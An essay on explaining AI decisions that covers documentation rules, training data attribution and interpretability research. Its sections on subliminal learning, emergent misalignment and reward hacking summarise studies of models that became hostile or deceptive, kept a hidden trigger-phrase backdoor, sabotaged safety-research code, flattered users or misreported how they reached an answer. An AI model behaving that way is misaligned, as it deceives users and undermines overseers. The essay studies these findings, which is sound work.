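The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, objected that an earlier version, NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), covered datasets and models but not whole AI systems. NIST had left systems out on the grounds that researchers had studied system documentation less and organisations had less practice with it. CDT replied that many of the most serious risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, a report by a civil society project on digital policy. CDT said it had found several research frameworks for documenting systems, and asked NIST to acknowledge the subject's importance and commit to future work on it.

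The July 2026 draft still leaves out systems and defers them to future work. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and weights alone, so even a filter that blocks harmful outputs from a chatbot falls outside the definition. They say they found no principled way to include some components and exclude others. The draft did move towards CDT on a smaller request, to distinguish data used for pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, on general text, and fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples.)

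CDT's objection is serious if the purpose is to explain decisions. Applicant A failed where applicant C had passed only because of the landlord's threshold. That threshold is in neither the training data nor the weights, so the landlord could complete both templates without mentioning it. NIST's point about immature practice is a reason not to fix a detailed format yet. It is a weaker reason to omit any entry for settings that change decisions, since organisations can list those without an agreed theory of systems.

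BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies, instead asked NIST for tiered documentation and more protection for proprietary information. The July draft advises organisations to omit proprietary and private details from public documents and to expect their internal documents to be more thorough.

### Public summaries in the EU and California

NIST's templates are voluntary, but the EU and California already require developers to publish information about training data. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission issued the template for these summaries in July 2025. California's requirement is in *Civil Code section 3111* and is usually known by its bill number, AB 2013. It covers generative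 AI systems, free or paid, released since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians.

| | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Scraped websites | A list of the main domains | No separate list |
| Quantity | Broad size ranges for each type of content | Number of data points, with ranges and estimates allowed |
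| Synthetic data | The models that generated them | Whether the developer used any |
| List of individual works | Not required | Not expressly required |

The EU's list of domains is the most specific item in either scheme. A provider must name the top 10 per cent of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies need only name the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A newspaper can use the list to find out whether its site was a major source, but a person with a small blog probably can't.

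*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists AB 2013's twelve topics in detail. They include whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether the data contain personal information or material protected by intellectual property rights, how and why the developer cleaned them, and when it collected them. Developers cover these topics in a "high-level summary". The law firm ECJ points out that legislators replaced a stricter requirement for a "description of each dataset" with this phrase, partly because a developer's choice of datasets can itself be a trade secret. ECJ also doubts that one collective summary is enough. A reader could hardly tell from a bare list of sources which dataset came from whom.

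OpenAI's summary, as Popular AI describes it, groups the data for the company's various systems into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. A reader can't use the summary to explain why one OpenAI model behaves differently from another, because the same description covers both. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular drawing would get at most a lead from it.

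The EU duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the Act, the Commission can enforce the duty from 2 August 2026. AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and remains in force, but xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, is challenging it in court. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, summarises the company's position that its datasets are valuable because they are secret, and that the law would force it both to reveal them and to speak against its will. In early March a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement while the case continues. The lawyer Loring (2026) stresses that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

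The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of the company's case, according to Atkins (2026) in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Popular AI reports that one judge also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and its ruling will decide only whether to suspend enforcement temporarily.

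### Training data attribution

A summary describes what went into a model, while an explanation of a particular output needs to connect that output with particular data. Training data attribution tries to make this connection by estimating how much each training example contributed. Leaving out one example and training the model again would measure its effect directly, but repeating this for millions of examples is hopelessly expensive. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang proposed a shortcut in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), using a method that statisticians had developed decades earlier:

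I(z, t) = -∇L(t, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is a training example, t is the test case whose output somebody wants to explain, and θ stands for the trained weights. L is the loss, a number that is higher the more wrong the model is. The formula estimates how quickly the loss on t would change if z counted for slightly more in training. It is easiest to read from right to left:

1. ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It lists how much that loss would rise with a small increase in each weight, so training on z pushes the weights the opposite way.
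2. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves around the trained weights. Its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the push from z into a movement. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small push moves the weights a long way. Where it is steep, the rest of the data hold them in place.
3. ∇L(t, θ) is the gradient of the loss on the test case, which converts the movement of the weights into a change in that loss.

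A positive result means that giving z more weight in training would make the model worse on t. Multiplying the result by -1/n estimates the effect of deleting z from a training set of n examples.

Suppose a landlord's model has one weight, θ, which is its forecast of how many days late any tenant will pay. The loss for each of 100 past tenants is half the squared difference between θ and the actual number of days, so training sets θ to the average, which is 4. One record has 54 days because of a typing error. A new tenant then pays 2 days late, so the forecast was too high and the loss is ½(4 - 2)² = 2.

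The gradient for the bad record is 4 - 54 = -50, the gradient for the new tenant is 4 - 2 = 2, and H is 1. The influence is -(2 × 1 × -50) = 100, so deleting the record should change the loss by -100/100 = -1, from 2 to 1. If the landlord deletes it and retrains, the average falls to about 3.49 and the loss to about 1.12. The estimate is slightly off because the formula approximates a curve with a straight line, but it correctly shows that the record is harmful and roughly by how much.

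The calculation also shows why the method needs both the data and the weights. Nobody could tell from the trained value of 4 alone that there was a record of 54 days, and someone with only the records would have to train the model before computing either gradient. In general, H also depends on all the training examples, so it would not be enough for a developer to disclose only the suspicious ones.

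#### How accurate it is on large models

The formula assumes that training has reached a point where the loss is lowest and curves upwards in every direction, which is usually not true of neural networks. H is also far too big to compute for a large language model. With 52 billion weights, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic approximated H for models of up to that size. In their smallest model, with 810 million weights, the most influential passages often just shared words with the query. In the largest, the passages were more often related to the query in theme. But a passage's influence nearly vanished when the researchers reversed the order of its key phrases.

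Results published in 2025 are mixed, partly because researchers test different things. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Zhe Li and colleagues found that influence functions mostly did not work. They fine-tuned models on mixed data and checked, for example, whether the method traced a harmful answer back to the harmful training examples. Simply comparing the model's internal representations of the texts worked better. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, training that had not converged, and changes in the weights that need not correspond to changes in behaviour. However, their tests mainly measure whether a method finds examples of the right kind and don't establish what the model would have done without them.

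*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, by Tyler Chang and colleagues, examines both questions using a model with 8 billion weights and a corpus of 160 billion tokens (words or word fragments). An ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact the model had produced. The researchers' gradient-based method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce the fact, which they checked by training the model a little more on each passage. The passages that state a fact may therefore differ from those the model learned it from, although the two matched more closely as model size and the amount of training text increased.

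The most accurate results come from *MAGIC* (2025), in which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom calculate derivatives through the whole course of training rather than only at its end. They tested the method's predictions of how removing data would change a model's outputs by removing random parts of the data and retraining. For small removals, the predictions matched the real changes almost perfectly, whereas those of earlier methods were only weakly correlated with them. Their largest experiments fine-tuned a model with about 2 billion weights, a much smaller task than pretraining a leading language model. The method also requires an exact replay of training, with the same data in the same order, and explaining each output takes an amount of computation comparable to a training run.

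Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues also point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) that training involves chance, such as the random starting weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. The question "What would the model have done without this example?" therefore has a range of answers. An investigator can ask about the average over many runs or about the particular run that produced the model. Answering the second question requires a record of that run as well as the data.

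#### What a matching passage proves

*OLMoTrace* (2025), by Jiacheng Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, describes a tool that avoids these calculations by finding text that a model's answer shares with its training data. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. The tool searches the training text, trillions of tokens, for passages that appear word for word in the answer. It keeps the longest matches and those made up of rarer words, retrieves documents that contain them, and lists the documents most relevant to the conversation first. An index prepared in advance lets it do this within seconds.

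Unlike influence estimates, the results are exact, because anyone can open a document and read the matching words. But Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as the cause of the answer. A model might produce "the capital of France is Paris" after seeing the fact in thousands of differently worded documents, and would probably still produce it if trained without the exact matches. A document that strongly affected the answer may also share no phrase with it. A match does prove that the words were in the training data, which can settle a dispute over whether the model made up a phrase, but users can't check for matches if the training data is secret.

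### Subliminal learning: when the content looks harmless

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found a case where reading the content of the training data gives almost no help in explaining a model's behavior. Full disclosure of the data may therefore not make an explanation possible, even with extensive searching.

Researchers instructed one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI language model, to love owls. They then asked this copy, the teacher, to continue lists of numbers, and kept only replies that consisted of up to ten whole numbers from 0 to 999 in a permitted format. They fine-tuned another copy, the student, on 10,000 of these replies without giving it the instruction about owls. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Training on numbers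 from a teacher without the instruction caused no such increase.

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with a more worrying trait. They used a teacher that fine-tuning had made hostile and deceptive, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student trained on this output gave misaligned answers, which express harmful aims or attitudes, to nearly 10 per cent of open questions. The rate was zero for the original model and below 1 per cent for students of ordinary teachers.

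Cloud and colleagues could not reliably find the trait in the data. Language models asked to classify the data failed to detect it, and a model that read the examples in its prompt, without training on them, did not acquire the preference. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, except that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same initial weights, passed traits to each other.

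Some short mathematics suggests why the starting weights matter. Suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights and the teacher's then change by a small amount, d. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jd, where J contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small training step to imitate the teacher, its weights change by

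s = η JᵀJd

where η is the step size. Multiplying this change by the teacher's gives d·s = η‖Jd‖², which can't be negative. The student's weights therefore never move against the teacher's change, and normally they move partly along with it, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models begin with different weights, their outputs differ for other reasons too, and the result no longer holds. The proof covers one small step of direct imitation, so it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after long training on generated text.

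*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Simon Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the signal to the few points in a list of numbers where teachers with different favourite animals would produce different next tokens. When the researchers excluded those points from training, most of the effect disappeared. Paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it too, so it seems to be fragile. The signal is therefore in the content after all, but an investigator can recognise it only by comparing the teacher with other possible teachers, which requires knowing which model the teacher was.

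Someone who asks why the student likes owls can therefore learn more from one line of provenance, "a copy of the same model, instructed to love owls, generated these numbers", than from all 10,000 lists. Current rules require only some of this information. A developer can comply with AB 2013 by stating that it used synthetic data. Under the EU template, the provider also names the model that generated the data, but the name would not reveal the model's instructions. NIST's draft recommends describing the algorithms and software used to generate synthetic data, and a conscientious developer could include the instructions there.

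### Emergent misalignment: when the same code has different effects

In a second hard case, the problem with the data is easy to see, but the effect on the model is much broader than the data would suggest. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples. In each, a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. None of the examples expresses a view about people or AI.

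Betley and colleagues then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of these answers claimed that AI should enslave humans. In a version of the work published in *Nature* in January 2026, they reported rates of up to 50 per cent in some models.

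A control experiment showed that the flawed code could not be the whole explanation. The researchers kept the assistant's code but changed the users' requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

| Fine-tuning data | User's request | Assistant's code | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary help with programming | Flawed | About 20% |
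| Educational | Flawed code for a legitimate purpose | The same flawed code | Almost none |
| Secure | Ordinary help with programming | Sound | Almost none |

This answers a contrastive question, why the first model became misaligned rather than the second. The datasets differed in whether the assistant appeared to be deceiving the user. A high-level summary would probably miss this difference, since "6,000 programming examples, some with security flaws" describes both datasets. Someone with access to the full datasets could see that the requests differ, but would need to train both models to learn that the difference mattered.

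Access to the full content of the training data is more useful in another of their experiments. They trained a model to write insecure code when a request contained a trigger phrase, and secure code otherwise. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1 per cent of the time without it, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would almost certainly have judged the model safe. Someone reading the training data would have a good chance of spotting the phrase, because it appears next to every flawed example.

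But seeing the training data does not mean one can predict its effects. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues note that experts surveyed before the original paper on emergent misalignment was published found its result highly unexpected. Turner and colleagues also produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports, in models with as few as half a billion weights. A rule requiring developers to disclose training on insecure code would therefore miss the other triggers.

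Researchers needed access to the models' internal states to explain why the effect spreads so widely. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI separated GPT-4o's internal activity into features and compared them before and after fine-tuning. One feature became much more active in the misaligned models. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to passages such as quotations from morally dubious characters. When the researchers increased its activity in the original model, the model gave misaligned answers. When they reduced it in a misaligned model, the model gave fewer such answers. They interpret this to mean that fine-tuning strengthened a kind of character the model had already learned during pretraining. If so, documentation of the 6,000 examples covers only part of the cause, and the rest is in a pretraining corpus that OpenAI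 has not published.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that context also matters in more realistic training. They used reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error with a score that rewards successful attempts, on programming tasks that the model could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat and also became misaligned in other ways, even sabotaging code meant for safety research. When the researchers added an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, the model still learned to cheat, but the broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. A description of the tasks, scores and attempts would be nearly identical for both runs, so an investigator would need the exact wording of the prompts to find the instruction that made the difference.

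## Computation: what code, weights and run records explain

Miles Wang and colleagues had the fine-tuning data that made GPT-4o misaligned, but they had to examine activity inside the model to explain why the misalignment spread so widely. People who want to investigate a system this way often ask for "the algorithm", which could mean a description of the method, the source code, the weights, or a log of a single run. Each helps explain something different, and even all four may not be enough. Researchers who had all four for a network that only adds two numbers still had to work out how it added them.

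### Creel's three forms of transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2019), the philosopher Kathleen Creel divides knowledge of a computation into three forms. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a system carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn input into output. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, including on which hardware and with which input data.

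Creel argues that some kinds of explanation require transparency, but she uses the word differently from NIST. She asks what skilled people can know about a system when nobody is hiding it from them. A company could therefore disclose everything it has, and its system could still be opaque in her sense.

Creel counts the learning algorithm and the trained model as separate algorithms, and all three forms of transparency apply to each.

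| | Learning algorithm | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Change each weight in proportion to the error, the input and the step size | Multiply three facts by their weights, add a constant, and convert the total to a probability |
| Structural | The code that reads the tenants' records, updates the weights and decides when to stop | The code that looks up an applicant's values and applies the stored weights |
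| Run | The records, starting weights and step size in the run that produced the -1.2 for filings | The applicant's values, the model version and the machine on the day of the decision |

An engineer could fill in every cell for the landlord. For a large language model, developers know the learning algorithm and can read the code for training and use, but they know little about which algorithm the trained model carries out. Creel makes this point about neural networks that classify images. At least for a smaller network, someone with the weights and a picture could trace every unit's response and predict the classification, but still wouldn't know why the network got the picture right or how much each unit contributed.

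Tracing a large computation is also impractical. A language model with 8 billion weights performs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 250 years to check the multiplications for a single token. The difficulty comes from the number of steps and the way they interact. Creel notes that the computer's speed is not an obstacle, since people can study logs after a program has finished.

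Knowing the algorithm does not guarantee knowing the code, either. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model through two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that others in the field had not noticed. Suppose the landlord's software has an error that drops everything after the decimal point in the income ratio, so that 2.5 becomes 2. An applicant with one year of rental history, a ratio of 2.5 and no filing should get a probability of 0.62 and pass, but would get 0.57 and fail. The published formula, though correct, would not explain the rejection.

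The algorithm and the code together also don't show what happened in a particular run. Creel gives the example of a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the telescope's memory and corrupt the data. Finding such an error requires knowing about the hardware and the state of the stored data during that flight.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Language models have a more ordinary version of this problem. The software usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, when the software always picks the most probable token, a model often doesn't give the same answer to the same prompt every time, although it should.

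In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines investigated why a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. It collected 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, with the temperature set to zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Next, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

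The differences begin with rounding. Computers usually store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which the computer rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

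The order of the calculations varies with the number of requests that a server processes together, called the batch size. To stay fast, the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, although no information passes between their requests. Many people thought the order varied because graphics processors do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable sequence. Thinking Machines found that this was not the cause, since multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time.

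The company then rewrote the operations so that the order of addition stayed the same whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten operations were slower. In a test with a smaller model, the standard software produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds, while an improved version of the fix took 42 seconds.

The weights and the prompt can explain why the model was almost equally likely to write "New York City" or "Queens", which is why a tiny rounding difference could decide between them. Explaining why it wrote "New York City" on one occasion requires a record of the run. Suppose a landlord used a language model to assess applications and a rejected applicant complained. If an auditor reran the same prompt and got an acceptance, that would not prove the landlord's log false. To reproduce the decision, the auditor would need the hardware and software versions,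 along with either software that removes the effect of batch size or a record of the conditions on the server.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training is also a run, and a record of what the developer changed can help explain a model's behaviour. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, OpenAI looked for the cause in the differences between this update and earlier training.

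OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, each of which scores the model's responses for some quality. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

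Adding users' ratings to the reward could make training favour flattery. In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9. With the main signal alone, training favours the frank answer. If the developer adds the users' ratings at half weight, the frank answer gets 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 and the flattering answer gets 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05, so training favours the flattering answer even though the frank one still scores higher on the main signal.

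OpenAI believes something like this happened. It says the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' feedback probably amplified the shift. It calls this an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It does not report retraining the model with one of the changes left out. Betley and colleagues in effect ran that kind of test when they altered the users' requests and kept the insecure code. OpenAI's history therefore identifies plausible causes without showing how much each contributed. An outsider with only the old and new weights would still learn far less. Comparing the two models could show that the new one flattered people more, but would give little reason to suspect the users' feedback.

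OpenAI's account also explains why it released the update, which nobody could learn from the weights. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. It also admits that its release notes contained too little information about the changes.

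### How a small network adds

OpenAI's explanation covers changes in training but not the mechanism inside the model that produced the flattery. Finding such a mechanism can be difficult even when the task is simple and researchers have full access to the model and its training. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours.

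"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" studies a small neural network trained to add, using about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The researchers had chosen the task, knew every possible sum, had the code, and could read every weight and intermediate value. They still did not know how the network correctly answered sums it had never seen. They had to reverse-engineer it, and found that it had learned to add by rotating points around a circle.

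An ordinary 12-hour clock is enough to follow the method. On it, 9 + 5 = 2.

1. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which gives (0, -1) for 9 and (-0.87, 0.5) for 5.
2. It combines them by multiplication, using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(a + b) = cos a cos b - sin a sin b = 0 × (-0.87) - (-1) × 0.5 = 0.5

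   sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (-1) × (-0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, which is two o'clock. The model scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point. The answer 2 gets the maximum score of 1, while 1 and 3 each get 0.87.

The right answer scores only slightly higher than the answers next to it. On a clock with 113 hours, those neighbours would score 0.998. The network solves this by doing the same calculation in parallel with several different angles per hour. If each hour counts as 150°, 9 + 5 comes to 2,100°, which is the same direction as 300°, the position of 2. The neighbouring answers are now 150° away, so adding the two scores widens the gap.

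| Answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | -0.87 | 0.00 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 8 | -1.00 | -1.00 | -2.00 |

There is strong evidence that the main network Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies. Its weights showed regular waves at those frequencies. Removing those frequencies ruined the network's performance, while removing the others did no harm.

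Copies of the weights that the researchers saved during training also helped to explain a sudden improvement in the network's performance. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new sums, then much later improved on new sums quite suddenly. The saved copies showed that the circular method had been developing gradually for some time, and that the sudden improvement came as the network got rid of its memorised answers. Neither the network's answers nor its final weights alone would have revealed this.

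### A second method for the same sums

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that not every network learns modular addition this way. They call this method the Clock and describe another, the Pizza, which averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates.

For 9 and 5, the average of (0, -1) and (-0.87, 0.5) is (-0.43, -0.25), which is at 210°, halfway between the two numbers. Doubling the angle gives 420°, the same direction as 60°, so the answer is again 2. Other pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the same line through the centre. For 1 and 1, for example, the midpoint is at 30°, and doubling that also gives 60°. The network can therefore find the answer from the line the midpoint falls on.

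The Pizza method, unlike the Clock, works poorly when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 4 is the exact centre, which has no direction. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a 113-hour clock, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal, so the network has to rely on its other speeds. The strength of the network's output for the right answer therefore depends on the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues used this pattern to help tell the two kinds of network apart.

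The method a network learned depended on design choices such as its width and how freely it could use attention, which a transformer uses to move information between tokens. Some networks combined methods. So someone can know that a network was built to add modulo 113, and that it gets every sum right, without knowing how it adds.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Gavin McCracken and colleagues dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They argue that both are versions of a more abstract procedure, related to a theorem that recovers a number from its remainders. The disagreement is partly about how much detail a description should include. An engineer who wants to know which sums will produce weak signals needs the more detailed description, in which the Clock and the Pizza differ.

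### Whether full access singles out one mechanism

The Clock and the Pizza usually belong to different networks, so careful study can establish which of them a given network uses. A harder case is one network with two explanations that both fit. An invented network that computes "exclusive or" shows how this can happen. Its answer should be 1 if exactly one of the inputs, x and y, is 1. It has four internal units:

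- A is x + y.
- B is 1 if x and y are both 1, and otherwise 0.
- C is 1 if x is 1 and y is 0, and otherwise 0.
- D is 1 if y is 1 and x is 0, and otherwise 0.

The output is ½(A - 2B) + ½(C + D), and the network answers 1 if this is above 0.25.

| x | y | ½(A - 2B) | ½(C + D) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

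Deleting either pair, A and B or C and D, leaves every answer correct. An analyst who tests only A and B will report that the network counts the ones and cancels the total if there are two, while one who tests only C and D will report that it detects one input without the other. Both analysts had complete access to the network, and each found a mechanism that works.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how common this is in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to recover an understandable algorithm from the parts of a neural network. They used networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation and test it against the field's own criteria. One approach is to find a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that reproduces its behaviour, and then interpret what it does. The other is to start with a possible algorithm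 and look for parts of the network that match it.

In a tiny network trained on exclusive or, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They could interpret each circuit in more than 500 ways on average, partly because an analyst has to sort a unit's numerical values into "true" and "false" before calling the unit an AND gate or an OR gate, and often more than one way of sorting them works. Starting from the algorithm instead of the circuit did not lead to a single answer either, because several algorithms matched the same network and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

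The totals depend on what counts as a different explanation, so the exact numbers matter less than the fact that there were so many. The researchers' criteria may also have been too weak. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes three criteria that researchers commonly use for circuits. A circuit should be faithful (it behaves as the network does), complete (it leaves out nothing that contributes) and minimal (it includes nothing unnecessary). In the invented network, completeness would rule out both analysts' reports, because each leaves out half of what produces the output. The correct explanation would then be that the network does both calculations and adds the results.

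Minimality instead favours keeping only one half, since either is enough to get the right answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which shares authors with the study by Méloux and colleagues, reports that many incompatible circuits remained even after selection for both faithfulness and minimality. Its title refers to an experiment in which a brain scan of a dead salmon, analysed by standard methods, appeared to show a response to pictures of people. Méloux and colleagues similarly found explanations even for networks with random weights, which had not learned anything.

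Another reply is that there is a fact about how the network works, even if it is hard to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that this may be true, but points out that finding the true algorithm still requires evidence that favours it over its rivals. It recommends testing more than whether a circuit still works when the rest of the network is removed. In the invented network, for instance, an analyst who raised C while leaving A and B alone would see the output change, and would know that it did not depend on A and B alone. Where no test can distinguish between the rivals, researchers should report all of them.

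Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Lacking one is less of a concern if the rival circuits all do the same thing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites one study that found structurally different circuits carrying out the same computation, but the paper's own rival circuits were not functionally interchangeable. If that is typical, two analysts following defensible procedures could give a regulator different accounts of the same model, and the choice between them would matter.

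### Tracing an addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Commercial language models are too large for anyone to list every possible explanation, so researchers trace the computation behind individual outputs. In a well-known example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a simpler substitute for parts of the model, whose features are easier to interpret than the original units. They then drew a diagram for a given prompt, showing which features influenced which others on the way to the output.

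The diagram showed two main paths running in parallel. One used the rough size of the two numbers to estimate that their sum was around 92. The other used only their last digits, and worked as a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues tested parts of this account by suppressing features in the model and checking whether its output changed as expected. They also found the feature for "6 plus 9" active in text that was not obviously about arithmetic. In one example, a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal, the model had to predict the year of publication. Adding 36 to the year before the first volume appeared gives the right year, so the feature was being used for the same addition there.

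When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This school method gives the right answer, but the researchers found no sign of it in the diagram. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing the sum. A reader who had only the reply would have no reason to doubt it, because the arithmetic is correct. The reply misdescribes how the model did the sum, much as some models misreport their use of hints, and the researchers needed access to the model's internal states to discover this.

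#### How much tracing recovers

The diagram is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why the model drew on one token rather than another. In a companion paper on a smaller research model, the substitute on its own chose the same next token as the original about half the time. The researchers make a diagram match the original model exactly by adding terms for whatever the substitute failed to capture, but these terms do not explain anything.

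More recent work has tested whether the parts that tracing identifies actually affect the model's answer. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, used a traced diagram of Qwen3-32B to find 18 neurons (internal units of the model) that appeared to be involved in a riddle about *The Lion King*. The correct answer was "Scar", and removing the 18 neurons made the model answer "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the model's probability for "Scar" at 0.91.

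Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined how much such a demonstration proves. He used smaller models, with up to about 1.7 billion weights, and did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and measured the effect of changing each of their 4,096 possible combinations.

The first experiment shows that a model's dependence on certain neurons does not establish that they store the relevant fact. Yavuz asked a model to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with values from questions about other countries also made hardly any difference. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question. The model depended on that constant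 signal, but there was no evidence that the signal carried information about a particular capital.

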